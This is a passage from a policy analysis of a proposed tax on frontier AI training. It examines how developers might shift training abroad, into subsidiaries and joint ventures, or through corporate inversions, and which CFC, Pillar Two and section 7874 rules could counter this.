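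The second half of ITIF's argument holds only if nearly all the lost training reappears elsewhere, which is unlikely while computing is scarce and some jobs are expensive to move. The argument is also weaker against a residence base, because an American developer would save no tax by building in Brazil, though untaxed foreign rivals might still grow.

### Evidence from carbon emissions

No country has taxed frontier training, so the closest evidence comes from carbon dioxide emissions, which also do the same harm wherever they happen. *Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studied the emissions that 1,970 large public companies, with headquarters in 48 countries, reported country by country between 2008 and 2015. It scored each country's environmental rules using a survey of business leaders on how strict the rules were and how well the government enforced them.

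When a company's home country had environmental rules that were stricter by one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ, its emissions were 29% lower at home and up to 43% higher abroad. The increase abroad offset much of the reduction at home, but the company's total direct emissions were still about 14% lower, a drop of 441,000 tons for the average company.

The estimated 14% drop in total emissions is less certain than the evidence that pollution moved. The average company emitted 1.85 million tons at home and 1.30 million abroad, so a 29% fall at home and a 43% rise abroad would almost cancel out. The 14% estimate comes from a separate calculation. It also shrinks by half when the researchers include indirect emissions, such as those from outsourced production, though only about 40% of the companies reported data on these. A developer could similarly outsource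 by paying another company to train a model for it.

Ben-David and colleagues also found that, holding foreign rules constant, tightening rules at home increased foreign emissions, but they found no sign that loosening rules abroad attracted pollution. In the most polluting industries, foreign emissions were twice as sensitive to home rules as in other industries. Frontier developers may resemble those industries, because computing is one of their largest costs.

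The comparison has limits. Many of the companies already had factories abroad to which they could shift production, while AI developers have to compete for scarce computing. On the other hand, a training run doesn't need to be near suppliers or customers, as a factory often does. A one-point difference in a survey of business leaders can't be converted into a tax rate, so the study can't predict how much training a 10% tax would drive out. It supports the expectation that a territorial tax would cause substantial but incomplete leakage. It offers little evidence on residence bases, because environmental rules mostly apply to pollution inside a country, whoever causes it.

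### The American deduction for research

The United States already has an income tax rule that discourages companies from moving research abroad. Under the Internal Revenue Code, a company can deduct the cost of domestic research immediately (*Title 26, §174A*), but it must spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years, starting from the middle of the year in which it spends the money (*26 U.S.C. § 174*). Tucker, Abdoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* that domestic research also lost its immediate deduction in 2022, until a 2025 law restored it.

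The delay is expensive. For each $100 of foreign research, a company deducts $3.33 in the first year, $6.67 in each of the next 14 years and $3.33 in the sixteenth. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of those deductions is:

3.33 + 6.67 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1¹⁴) + 3.33/1.1¹⁵ ≈ $53.24

An immediate deduction would be worth the full $100. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the foreign deductions save the company $11.18 in tax instead of $21, a loss of $9.82. At a 5% discount rate, the loss is about $6.

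For a profitable developer, this rule could offset nearly all of a 10% territorial tax. Suppose country A is the United States and D can't deduct the training tax from its income. If D trains at home, it spends $6 billion, saves $1.26 billion in income tax by deducting that spending, and owes $0.6 billion in training tax, for a net cost of $5.34 billion. If it trains abroad, it spends $6.24 billion and gets deductions worth $0.70 billion, for a net cost of $5.54 billion, so D now does better by staying.

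But a deduction has no immediate value to a company that owes no income tax, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Suppose D will first owe income tax in five years and can carry its unused deductions forward without limit. The gap between domestic and foreign research then falls from $9.82 to about $3.10 per $100. Training would cost D $5.82 billion at home and $5.62 billion abroad, so D would move after all. The rule therefore does least to deter moves by the young, unprofitable developers that do much of the frontier training.

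The rule also gives a company a reason to give up American tax residence. If D is profitable, the slower deductions on its existing $4 billion of foreign training cost it about $0.39 billion for each year's spending. It could avoid that cost as a foreign company. Ashraf and Cole warn in *The Hidden Costs of Foreign R&D Amortization* that the rule may discourage American tax residence. They add that it puts American companies at a disadvantage when bidding for foreign research businesses, the kind of distortion that worried Desai and Hines.

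Ashraf and Cole also argue that penalizing foreign research is unlikely to bring it home, because it usually supports domestic research instead of replacing it. For example, a company might adapt an American product to another country's language or regulations. Their argument is less convincing for frontier training, since a data center in Finland can do the same job as one in Iowa.

It is unclear whether the rule applies to foreign servers that a developer controls from the US. The law defines foreign research as research conducted outside the United States. Under the IRS's *Guidance on Amortization of Specified Research or Experimental Expenditures under Section 174* (2023), this depends on where a company performs the research activities, which for software include designing, building and testing it. The guidance counts equipment rent, electricity and depreciation as research costs.

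Suppose D's engineers in San Francisco design a model, then start and monitor its training run on chips in Norway. If the research activity is the engineers' work, the rent for the chips is a domestic research cost, and D can deduct it immediately. If the activity is the training run, it takes place in Norway, and D must spread the cost over 15 years. The research tax credit raises a similar problem. Its rules for rented computers date from when users sat at terminals connected to a central processor, and The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, notes that cloud computing is very different. If the engineers' location determines where the research takes place, the deduction rule gives D a reason to keep its researchers, but not its computers, in the United States.

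## Does the tax follow training into foreign subsidiaries and joint ventures?

Under a residence base, D saves no tax by moving its computers abroad, as long as the tax covers whichever company uses them there. Covering a foreign subsidiary takes a special rule, because the law generally treats a parent and each of its subsidiaries as separate taxpayers, even if the parent owns every share. If country A taxes only training by companies resident in A, a subsidiary that D sets up in Norway to do the training is a foreign company and owes A nothing.

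Suppose D's $4 billion of foreign training has three parts. A wholly owned Norwegian subsidiary spends $2.5 billion. A joint venture, owned equally by D and a foreign investment fund, spends $1 billion. D itself spends the remaining $0.5 billion renting computers from a foreign cloud company. A tax on the parent alone would cover D's $6 billion at home and the $0.5 billion of rented computing, so D would owe $0.65 billion instead of $1 billion.

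D could cut the bill much further. Its Norwegian subsidiary could rent D's data centers in A and take over the training there too. D would then owe only the $50 million on its rented computing, without moving any chips. A management test might give the subsidiary the same residence as D if D's executives made its decisions, as happened to the African subsidiaries in *Bullock v Unit Construction*. A more reliable remedy is *attribution*, which treats a subsidiary's income or activity as its owner's. Income tax law has applied it to foreign subsidiaries since the 1960s.

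### The American rules for controlled foreign corporations

Before 1962, an American company could usually leave profits in a foreign subsidiary and owe no American tax on them until the subsidiary paid a dividend. Companies used this rule to collect interest and royalties in tax havens. Congress responded with Subpart F of the tax code, which taxes American owners on some of the income of a *controlled foreign corporation* (CFC) in the year the CFC earns it, whether or not they receive any of the money.

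The first step is to decide whether Americans control the company. Under govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, a foreign company is a CFC if "United States shareholders" own more than 50% of its votes or of the value of its stock on any day of its tax year. Weil's *Moore of the Same* explains that only an American person or company with a stake of at least 10% counts as a United States shareholder. If country A were the United States, D's joint venture would not be a CFC, because D owns exactly half. It would be one if a second American developer owned the other half, since the test adds their stakes. A foreign laboratory owned by eleven unrelated American investors with 9% each would not be a CFC, because none of them reaches the 10% threshold.

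The test also covers chains of companies. Suppose D owns 60% of a foreign holding company, which owns 60% of a training company. The training company is a CFC because, for the control test, the statute treats a company with more than half of another's votes as having all of them. D's share of the training company's income is still 36%, which is 60% of 60%.

The second step is to decide which income to attribute. Subpart F mostly covers passive income, such as interest, dividends and royalties, because companies can easily move it between countries. In 2017 Congress added a tax on "global intangible low-taxed income", which despite its name covered most of a CFC's remaining profit, except for a yearly return of 10% on the subsidiaries' buildings and equipment. A July 2025 law renamed the income "net CFC tested income" and ended that exemption, according to EY (2025). Bloomberg Law's *How the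 OBBBA's International Tax Rule Changes Impact MNEs* gives the new rates, which took effect in 2026.

| | 2018–2025 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt return on buildings and equipment | 10% a year | None |
| Share of the income that the owner can deduct | 50% | 40% |
| American tax rate before credits | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Share of foreign tax that the owner can credit | 80% | 90% |
| Foreign tax rate at which the American tax reaches zero | About 13.1% | 14% |

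For an American company with enough taxable income at home, the calculation since 2026 is roughly:

American tax = 21% × 60% × CFC income − 90% × foreign tax

If a CFC earns $1 billion before tax and pays 5% to its host country, its American owner's U.S. tax is $126 million before credits. A $45 million credit reduces that to $81 million.

The end of the exemption matters for data centers because a subsidiary with $10 billion of chips and buildings could previously earn $1 billion a year before its owner owed anything under the 2017 rule. Schneider Downs' *One Big Beautiful Bill International Tax Highlights* notes that companies with a lot of depreciable equipment may now have more income to report.

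### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a plan that included a minimum tax, known as Pillar Two. Under the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* (2021), if a large multinational pays less than the minimum rate on its profits in a country, an additional charge makes up the difference. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, the minimum is 15% and applies to groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue.

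The country where the profit arises can collect the difference first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent's country can collect it under the *income inclusion rule*, which works much like a CFC rule. Suppose D's subsidiary earned $1 billion in a country that taxed it at 5%. Country A would charge D the remaining 10%, or $100 million, before an allowance for local staff and equipment. If A did not apply the rule, other countries where the group operates could collect the money under the undertaxed profits rule.

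Starting in 2026, American groups are exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. On January 5, 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with headquarters in a country whose own rules they recognize as comparable. Grant Thornton's *OECD Side by Side Pillar 2* notes that the United States is the only country on the list so far. American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). Ireland, for example, can still collect the minimum tax on an American developer's Irish profits, but France can't collect it on the developer's profits in Bermuda.

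The same could happen to an international training tax. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so the US government could demand an exemption for them. The tax would then cover little frontier training.

### Why rules about profit miss training

Both the CFC rules and Pillar Two attribute income, but training is an expense. If D's Norwegian subsidiary spends $2.5 billion on training in a year and sells nothing, it has no income to attribute, so D would owe nothing for the subsidiary under either set of rules. A 10% training tax would cost $250 million.

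The subsidiary's losses could even reduce D's other taxes, because the American rule combines the results of a company's CFCs, so losses in one offset profits in another. The slow deduction for foreign research limits this, because the subsidiary could deduct only about $83 million of its $2.5 billion of research spending in the first year. If it earned $1 billion from customers that year, it would therefore report about $917 million of income despite losing $1.5 billion in cash. D would owe about $116 million on that income before foreign tax credits, unless it had losses at home to absorb it. The American developers with the largest losses would therefore usually owe little.

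These losses may be temporary. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues, four tax advisers at KPMG, note in *No Need to Reboot* (2026) that many companies in the AI supply chain expect most of their profits to come later. A corrective tax can't wait for those profits, because a model may be dangerous long before its developer makes money. Profit is also a poor measure of risk. Two developers could train equally dangerous models with the same amount of computing, and only the one with the more popular product would owe a tax on profits.

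Windfall Trust proposes building on Pillar Two by raising the minimum rate for the most profitable companies, perhaps to 25%. That might be a good way to share the gains from AI, which is its purpose, but it would not tax a developer that was still losing money.

### Attributing training instead of income

A training tax can borrow the ownership tests from the CFC rules, but it has to attribute spending or computing operations. If S is what D itself spends on training, and each related company i spends Sᵢ, then:

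Tax = t × (S + a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + …)

Here, t is the tax rate and aᵢ is the share of company i's training that the law attributes to D. The difficult choice is how to set aᵢ.

A *majority-control rule* attributes all of a company's training to D if D owns more than half of it, and none otherwise. *Proportional attribution* uses D's ownership share, so half of the joint venture's training counts as D's. A *direction rule* attributes a training run to whoever decides what to train, when to start and when to stop, regardless of who owns the company that does the work. With a 10% tax, and with D directing the subsidiary's runs, D would owe the following amounts in millions of dollars:

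| D's training | Spending | Parent only | Majority control | Proportional | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 6,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Owned subsidiary | 2,500 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Half-owned joint venture | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 if D directs it, otherwise 0 |
| Rented from a foreign cloud | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **650** | **900** | **950** | **1,000 or 900** |

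In this example, the majority-control rule collects only $50 million less than proportional attribution, but that assumes D keeps its current ownership stakes. If D sold half of its Norwegian subsidiary to a foreign fund, it would save $250 million a year under the majority-control rule. It would still have half of the subsidiary's votes and could keep its authority over training by contract. The same sale would save D $125 million under proportional attribution, and nothing under the direction rule if D kept choosing the training runs.

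The American rules use majority control to decide whether a company is a CFC, then attribute income to each owner in proportion to its stake. This makes the tax increase at the threshold smaller. If D increased its stake in the joint venture from 50% to 51%, its bill would rise by $51 million, compared with $100 million under a pure majority-control rule.

Proportional attribution works best if several countries have training taxes. If the fund's home country used the same rule, each country would tax half of the venture's training, with no gap or overlap, whereas if both used majority control, neither would tax any of it. But proportional attribution also taxes investors on training they can't influence. With a 10% stake in a foreign laboratory that spent $5 billion a year, D would owe $50 million. The tax might discourage D from investing in the laboratory, but it would give the people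 choosing the training runs little reason to change them. A minimum stake, like the 10% in the American test, would at least spare investors with smaller stakes.

The direction rule fits a corrective tax better because it taxes whoever makes the decision. Its weakness is that D and the fund could agree on paper that the fund directs the venture's training. The tax authority would have to look past the agreement to see whose staff chose the data and the size of the model, who received the finished model first, and who would bear the cost if the run failed. The American research credit already depends on facts like these. A company that hires others to do research can generally claim the credit only if it has to pay even when the research fails and has a right to the results.

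Country A could also combine these rules by attributing to D all the training of its majority-owned subsidiaries, any other runs it directs, and its ownership share of everything else. D would then owe $1 billion if it directed the joint venture's training and $950 million if it didn't. Selling half of the Norwegian subsidiary would save D at most $125 million, and only if it gave up control of the training.

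When a developer rents computers, it can be unclear which company is doing the training. Plowgian and colleagues distinguish model owners, such as OpenAI and Mistral, from the cloud companies that supply the computing. If the tax falls on whoever operates the computers, D's $0.5 billion of rented training is attributed to a foreign cloud company and falls outside the residence base. If it falls on the customer developing the model, D owes $50 million. A residence base therefore has to define the taxpayer as the model's developer, which leaves the tax authority with the problem of checking a foreign cloud company's records.

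A would also have to ignore payments within the group. If the Norwegian subsidiary trained models for D and charged D for the service, both companies would record the same training as spending. If the tax applied only above a certain amount of training compute, A would have to compare each model's total compute with the threshold before dividing it among the owners. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and the joint venture trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶. If A divided first, each partner's half would fall below the threshold and neither would owe anything. Without this rule, two subsidiaries could also avoid the tax by each doing part of one model's training.

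### How companies have responded to CFC rules

Economists have studied how multinationals respond when a country attributes their subsidiaries' income to the parent. Germany's controlled foreign company (CFC) rules are a useful case because they apply only to passive income from low-tax countries. Before 2001, a country counted as low-tax if its rate was below 30%, and the threshold after that was 25%.

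Ruf and Weichenrieder (2012), in *The Taxation of Passive Foreign Investment*, used data that German companies had to report to their central bank from 1996 to 2006. They compared the passive assets, mainly bonds and shares, that each group held in countries on either side of the threshold. In their main estimate, which covered 30,815 observations and controlled for the countries' tax rates, size, wealth and corruption, a subsidiary's passive assets were about 54% lower below the threshold. The paper gives the fall as about 77% because it reads the coefficient of −0.771 directly as a percentage, but assets were measured on a logarithmic scale, so the exact figure is 1 − e^(−0.771). A second method, which also included subsidiaries with no passive assets, gave a fall of about 56%.

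The rules also affected where groups put such subsidiaries. Ruf and Weichenrieder studied 1,242 parent companies and 77 possible host countries. Falling below the threshold reduced a country's chance of hosting a subsidiary with substantial passive assets by 37% or 55%, depending on the method. Some money stayed in tax havens anyway. In 2006, German groups had €1.6 billion of passive assets in the Cayman Islands and only €67 million of buildings, equipment and intangible assets.

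Clifford (2017), in *Taxing multinationals beyond borders*, extended the question to 22 countries' CFC rules, using company accounts from 2003 to 2013. Most of these rules also have a tax-rate threshold. Subsidiaries' financial profit was about 20% of their operating profit just below the threshold and more than 40% just above it. Within the same group, a subsidiary below the threshold reported about 20% less financial profit than one above it.

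Countries below the threshold may differ from those above it in other ways, so Clifford also studied subsidiaries that crossed it because of a tax reform. When Finland cut its corporate tax rate to 24.5% in 2012, Finnish subsidiaries of German companies fell below Germany's 25% threshold, but those of British companies stayed above Britain's. Using reforms like this one, Clifford estimated that falling below the threshold reduced a subsidiary's financial profit by 14%. This is the most convincing evidence of the three because it compares subsidiaries in the same country whose parents are in different countries.

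The same groups reported the missing profit in countries with higher taxes, including the parent's own. In the 2019 journal version of *Taxing multinationals beyond borders*, Clifford finds that about half of the extra tax revenue went to the country enforcing the rule. Companies also placed more new subsidiaries in countries with tax rates just above the threshold and fewer in countries below it. So one country can change where multinationals report profits without waiting for others to cooperate.

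A training tax should not copy the threshold, though. Suppose A attributed foreign training to D only if the host country's training tax was below 5%, and gave credit for whatever the host charged. If Norway taxed the Norwegian subsidiary at 4%, D's group would pay $100 million to Norway and $150 million to A. At 5%, it would pay $125 million to Norway and nothing to A, so host countries would have a reason to charge exactly 5%. Without the threshold, the group would pay a total of $250 million in either case, and D would have no tax reason to prefer one host over another.

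The studies are less informative about joint ventures. Ruf and Weichenrieder left out subsidiaries in which the German investor owned less than 90%, and Clifford's main estimates cover only wholly owned ones, so neither study can show how many companies would cut their stakes to 50% to escape attribution. Financial assets are much easier to move than data centers, so companies might respond more slowly to a rule about training. Some might move the parent instead, as several British companies did over Britain's CFC rules.

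American companies have also found a way around their own country's version. Since 1997, they have been able to choose whether American tax law treats many of their foreign subsidiaries as separate companies. If two subsidiaries are treated as one company, the law ignores any loan between them, along with the interest that Subpart F would have attributed. Both studies cite work by the economists John Mutti and Harry Grubert on this method. The method would be much less useful for avoiding a training tax, because the group would still be running the computers and paying outside suppliers for chips and electricity.

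### When a subsidiary owns the weights

Training mainly produces a file of the model's parameters, or *weights*. A group can choose which of its companies owns that file. Suppose a subsidiary in Bermuda pays for the training, owns the weights and licenses them to D for $1 billion a year. D deducts the royalty from its income in country A, and the subsidiary collects it in a low-tax country, as with the tax-haven patents in Marian's example.

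CFC rules were designed partly for this arrangement. Germany's rules would attribute the royalty to a German parent, and US rules would attribute the subsidiary's profit to an American parent under either Subpart F or the 2017 tax. How well CFC rules would work for model weights is uncertain, because Ruf and Weichenrieder's data did not cover royalties or distinguish intangible assets from buildings and equipment.

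Ownership of the weights should make no difference to a training tax as long as the owner is a majority-owned subsidiary. If the Bermuda company does the training, the majority-control rule attributes it to D. If D does the training under a contract with the Bermuda company, the training is D's own activity. The tax would fail only if A charged the legal owner of the finished model and did not attribute that company's training to its parent.

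The tax is harder to apply when D doesn't control the company that owns the weights. Suppose the half-owned joint venture spends $1 billion training a model, keeps the weights, and gives D an exclusive license for $1.1 billion. Formally, D is only a customer. But if D agreed to the license before the training began and specified the model it wanted, it in effect ordered the training run. A direction rule could count the $1 billion as D's spending and exclude the venture's $100 million profit.

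Country A couldn't apply this to every license without turning the training tax into a tax on using AI. An insurer that licenses a finished model had no say in whether the developer trained it. Timing and exclusivity are reasonable ways to distinguish a license like D's from one like the insurer's, though developers would adapt to them. For example, D might wait until training was over to sign anything, and rely on an informal understanding with the venture until then.

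### Legal limits on attribution

In the European Union, the main limit on controlled foreign company (CFC) rules comes from a case brought by Cadbury Schweppes, a chocolate and drinks company. It had two subsidiaries in Dublin that raised money and lent it to the rest of the group. Ireland taxed them at 10%. Britain's CFC rules applied to majority-owned subsidiaries that paid less than three quarters of the tax they would have owed in Britain, and in 2000 Britain claimed about £8.6 million from the company on one subsidiary's 1996 profits. Cadbury Schweppes argued that this violated its freedom to set up businesses in other member states.

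The European Court of Justice's *United Kingdom Legislation on Controlled Foreign Companies* (2006) summarizes the ruling, which lets a member state apply controlled foreign company rules only to "wholly artificial" arrangements meant to escape its tax. Choosing Dublin for its low taxes did not by itself make the subsidiaries artificial. The national court had to look at objective evidence of a real business, especially premises, staff and equipment.

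A data center would probably meet that standard. If Mistral, the French developer, trained its models through a Swedish subsidiary with its own building and thousands of chips, France would struggle to call the subsidiary artificial, even if it had few employees. An EU country that copied the CFC rules for its training tax might therefore have to exempt most training that really takes place elsewhere in the EU.

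A different design might survive a court challenge. The court objected to the British rules because they treated British parents differently depending on how much tax their subsidiaries paid. France could instead tax every French parent on all its subsidiaries' training, in France or abroad, regardless of how much tax the host country charges. It could also use a direction rule to tax Mistral's parent company for decisions that its own staff make in Paris. France would also have a justification that Britain lacked, because its tax would aim to reduce a danger to the public as well as protect revenue. No court has ruled on a tax like this, so its chances are hard to judge.

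Germany and many other EU countries rewrote their CFC rules after the ruling. Ruf and Weichenrieder (2013) found that German multinationals then more strongly preferred to keep passive assets in low-tax European countries rather than in similar countries outside Europe. If an EU training tax had to exempt subsidiaries elsewhere in the EU, developers would have a similar reason to train in a member state without its own training tax.

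In the United States, the limits come from the Constitution, which requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. This is so impractical that Congress avoids such taxes. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from the requirement. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), a couple who owned about 13% of an Indian company challenged a one-time 2017 tax on the past profits of American-controlled foreign companies. They argued that the company's profits were not their income because they had never received any of the money.

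The Supreme Court upheld the tax 7–2, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moore v. United States*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion held that Congress may attribute a company's realized but undistributed income to its shareholders and tax them on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income* (2024) stresses that the decision was narrow. The holding applies when Congress taxes the shareholders and not the company itself, and the opinion relies heavily on the long history of Subpart F.

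*Moore* therefore supports attribution in general, but does not settle whether Congress could attribute training. If a training run produces no income, the government would probably have to defend the charge as an excise, a tax on an activity, which Congress doesn't have to apportion among the states by population. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that even if the 2017 tax were not a valid income tax, it might be an excise on "the privilege of doing business through a controlled foreign corporation". That description would suit a tax on training through a foreign subsidiary, but no other justice joined the opinion.

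Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the majority had approved attribution too quickly. Barrett wrote that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids arbitrary attribution, and that whether Congress can attribute income to a shareholder depends on the shareholder's relationship to that income. If the same reasoning applied to training, Congress would have a strong case for taxing D on training by its wholly owned subsidiary, and probably on training that D directed in a joint venture. It would have more trouble justifying a tax on a 10% shareholder for training that the shareholder could neither order nor prevent.

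## Can the parent company escape by reincorporating abroad?

Attribution works only while the group's top company is resident in the taxing state. An inversion would put a new foreign parent above D, and country A would no longer have a resident owner to tax on training by the group's foreign companies. American companies have used inversions since the 1980s to reduce their income tax, and the government has blocked one method after another. Under current American rules, a large developer would gain almost nothing by reincorporating on its own. To benefit, it would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than a quarter of its own value, and its shareholders might then owe more tax than the move saved.

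### How an inversion works

Suppose country A is the United States and D is a Delaware corporation. D sets up a small subsidiary in Bermuda, which issues new shares to D's shareholders in exchange for their D shares. The shareholders now own the Bermuda company, which owns D. *Expectations and Expatriations* (Desai and Hines 2002) explains that this is called an inversion because the old subsidiary becomes the parent and the old parent becomes the subsidiary.

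D's owners, staff, offices and chips stay the same, at least at first. *Corporate Inversions and Economic Performance* (Rao 2015) found that, over time, inverted companies moved a larger share of their staff and investment abroad than other companies did, according to a summary in the Tax Policy Center's *What are inversions, and how did TCJA affect them?* The comparison is observational, so it can't show that inverting caused the shift.

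D remains a Delaware corporation after the inversion, so a residence base would still cover any training it did. The group saves tax by having other companies in the group do the training. It could transfer the Norwegian subsidiary from D to the Bermuda parent, so that the subsidiary's $2.5 billion of training would no longer be attributed to D. The Bermuda parent could also sign the contracts for future training runs, including runs in American data centers. Inverted companies have moved income out of their American companies in much the same way. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) notes that they generally try to reduce the foreign operations that their American subsidiaries own.

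Reincorporating abroad is less of a threat to a country with a management-and-control test, because a Bermuda parent run from London would probably still be a UK resident. The United States bases residence on place of incorporation, so it has had to write special rules for inversions.

### The early inversions

The first inversion that CBO identifies came in 1983, when McDermott, an engineering and construction company, moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. The next came in 1994, when the cosmetics company Helen of Troy moved to Bermuda. According to *Are Corporate Inversions Good for Shareholders?* (Babkin, Glover and Levine, 2016), the IRS responded by making American shareholders pay capital gains tax when their company inverts, even if they keep their new shares. This tax could cost shareholders a lot of money, but companies could still leave.

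Many companies reincorporated abroad, or "inverted," in the late 1990s and early 2000s, including the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand and the conglomerate Tyco. Most chose Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which have no corporate income tax. Six companies with combined assets of $13 billion inverted in 1999, and three with combined assets of $22 billion did so in 2001. When the toolmaker Stanley Works announced its own plan, its market value rose by more than the expected tax savings on foreign income could explain. Desai and Hines took this as a sign that investors also expected the company to pay less tax on its American income.

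Congress ended these simple inversions with section 7874 of the tax code, which it passed in October 2004 but applied to deals completed after March 4, 2003. Inversions had already slowed in 2003 because companies expected the law to be retroactive, according to CBO. A training tax would need a similarly retroactive rule, since developers could otherwise leave while the legislature was still debating the tax.

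### The ownership test in section 7874

The law's basic idea is that a company hasn't really become foreign if the same people still own it. The Internal Revenue Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents* set three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A foreign company acquires, directly or indirectly, substantially all the property of an American corporation. Buying the corporation's shares counts.
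2. The American corporation's former shareholders end up with at least 60% of the foreign company's stock, by votes or by value, because of the shares they used to hold. This percentage is called *ownership continuity*.
3. The combined group does not have substantial business activities in the country where the foreign company is incorporated.

In D's Bermuda inversion, ownership continuity is 100%. To lower it, D has to merge with a real foreign company whose own shareholders take part of the new parent. If D is worth $300 billion, its partner is worth P billion, and everyone is paid in stock, then:

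Ownership continuity = 300 ÷ (300 + P)

The tax treatment depends on which side of two thresholds the result falls.

| Ownership continuity | Value of D's foreign partner | Treatment of the new foreign parent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | $75 billion or less | Taxed as an American company |
| 60% to just under 80% | More than $75 billion, up to $200 billion | Foreign, but the group faces penalties |
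| Under 60% | More than $200 billion | Foreign, with no penalties under section 7874 |

A larger developer would need a larger partner. A developer worth $1 trillion would need a partner worth more than $250 billion to get below 80% and more than $667 billion to get below 60%. Few foreign companies are that large, and the developer would have to persuade one of them to merge.

If ownership continuity is 80% or more, the inversion fails completely. The new parent counts as American "for purposes of this title", meaning the whole federal tax code, and no tax treaty can override this. If Congress put a training tax in the tax code and applied it to domestic corporations, the rule would cover it without new wording. D could even end up worse off, because if it merged with a foreign laboratory worth $50 billion, ownership continuity would be about 86%, and the laboratory's training would become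 attributable to an American parent too.

If the old shareholders own between 60% and 80% of the new parent, the law makes leaving expensive but does not stop it. For ten years, the old American company must pay tax on its *inversion gain*, which is mainly what it earns by transferring or licensing property to its new foreign affiliates. It generally can't use past losses to reduce this tax, which would matter to AI developers because they have large losses. If D transferred models and designs worth $50 billion to its new parent, and had already deducted the cost of making them, it would owe 21% of the full amount, or $10.5 billion.

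But none of these penalties applies to training itself. Suppose D merged with a foreign company worth $100 billion, which would make ownership continuity 75%. The foreign parent could then train the group's next model without owing a residence-based training tax, although D would pay tax on the knowledge it licensed to the parent for that training. A legislature that borrowed section 7874 for a training tax would therefore want to treat the new parent as domestic at a threshold much lower than 80%. Presidents Obama and Biden both proposed lowering the threshold to 50% for the income tax, and a 2026 Senate bill would apply a 50% test to AI companies.

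### The exception for real business abroad

Section 7874 does not apply if the group has substantial business activities in the new parent's country, but Congress left the Treasury to define "substantial." At one point, 10% of the group's business was enough. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) reports that the insurance broker Aon and the drilling companies Ensco and Rowan used this exception to move to Britain without merging with another company.

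In 2012, the Treasury raised the requirement to 25%. The new parent's country must have at least that share of the group's employees, payroll, tangible assets and income, each measured separately. The parent must also be a tax resident there, unless the country has no corporate income tax. Marples and Gravelle say the change effectively closed this route, though Cardtronics, a cash machine operator, announced in 2016 that it would move to Britain under the stricter test.

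A frontier developer would struggle to qualify for this exception. If D owned a data center in Abu Dhabi that held 40% of its equipment, it would easily meet the asset requirement, but it would also need a quarter of its staff, pay and income there, and data centers employ few people. The exception is more useful to a developer whose researchers are already abroad.

### Mergers and the Treasury's response

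After 2004, companies that wanted to leave mostly looked for foreign merger partners. In 2012, the industrial company Eaton merged with Cooper, a smaller Irish-incorporated company that had been American until it inverted before the 2004 law. Eaton's shareholders received 73% of the new Irish parent, and Eaton's chief executive ran it. Eaton expected $165 million of tax savings in 2016, out of total savings of $535 million.

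In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies proposed inversions. Their combined assets were about $300 billion, more than those of all 48 companies that had inverted in the previous two decades. The Treasury responded with a notice in September 2014, another in November 2015, and regulations in April 2016. It could move quickly because section 7874 lets it write rules that "treat stock as not stock" when calculating ownership continuity.

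The resulting rules, and one in the statute, prevent companies from making the foreign side of a merger look larger than it is. The IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2018) contains the resulting rules in their final form. The table applies each rule to a different plan that D might try.

| D's plan | Ownership continuity without the rule | What the rule does | Ownership continuity with the rule |
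|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with an $80 billion company that holds $50 billion of cash and bonds | 78.9% | Leaves out stock backed by the partner's passive assets, if they exceed half of its property | 90.9% |
| Pay shareholders a special $60 billion dividend, then merge with a $70 billion company | 77.4% | Adds the unusual payout back to D's side | 81.1% |
| Create a foreign parent that sells $80 billion of new shares to the public | 78.9% | Leaves out stock sold in a related public offering | 100% |
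| Merge with a $100 billion French company and put the parent in Ireland, where neither has much business | 75% | Leaves out the French company's shareholders | 100% |
| Merge with a $220 billion company that issued $120 billion of its stock to buy American companies in the past three years | 57.7% | Leaves out stock from those purchases | 75% |

In the first four cases, the new parent would still count as American. The public offering rule matters especially to AI developers because they raise so much money from new investors. Without that rule, D could have gone public while moving abroad and used the new investors to dilute the old investors' stake.

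The Treasury also acted against "spinversions", in which an American group puts one division into a new foreign company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders. Alphabet, for example, might try this with its AI laboratories and leave its search business in the United States. Section 7874 applies only when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American corporation's property, so moving a single division could avoid it. Since 2014, however, the Treasury has treated the new foreign company as American.

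The rule on repeated purchases ended the largest inversion ever attempted. In November 2015, the drug company Pfizer agreed to merge with Allergan, an Irish company. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the combined company, so section 7874 would not have applied. Allergan was large enough to keep their share that low only because it had absorbed several American companies. Its predecessor Actavis had inverted in 2013 by merging with an Irish company, and then bought Forest Laboratories and the original Allergan.

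On April 4, 2016, the Treasury announced that it would disregard stock that a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, cited by Marples and Gravelle, estimated that Pfizer's shareholders would own roughly 70% of the merged company under this rule. That implies that the Treasury would have disregarded about 45% of the stock going to Allergan's shareholders. Pfizer abandoned the merger on April 6.

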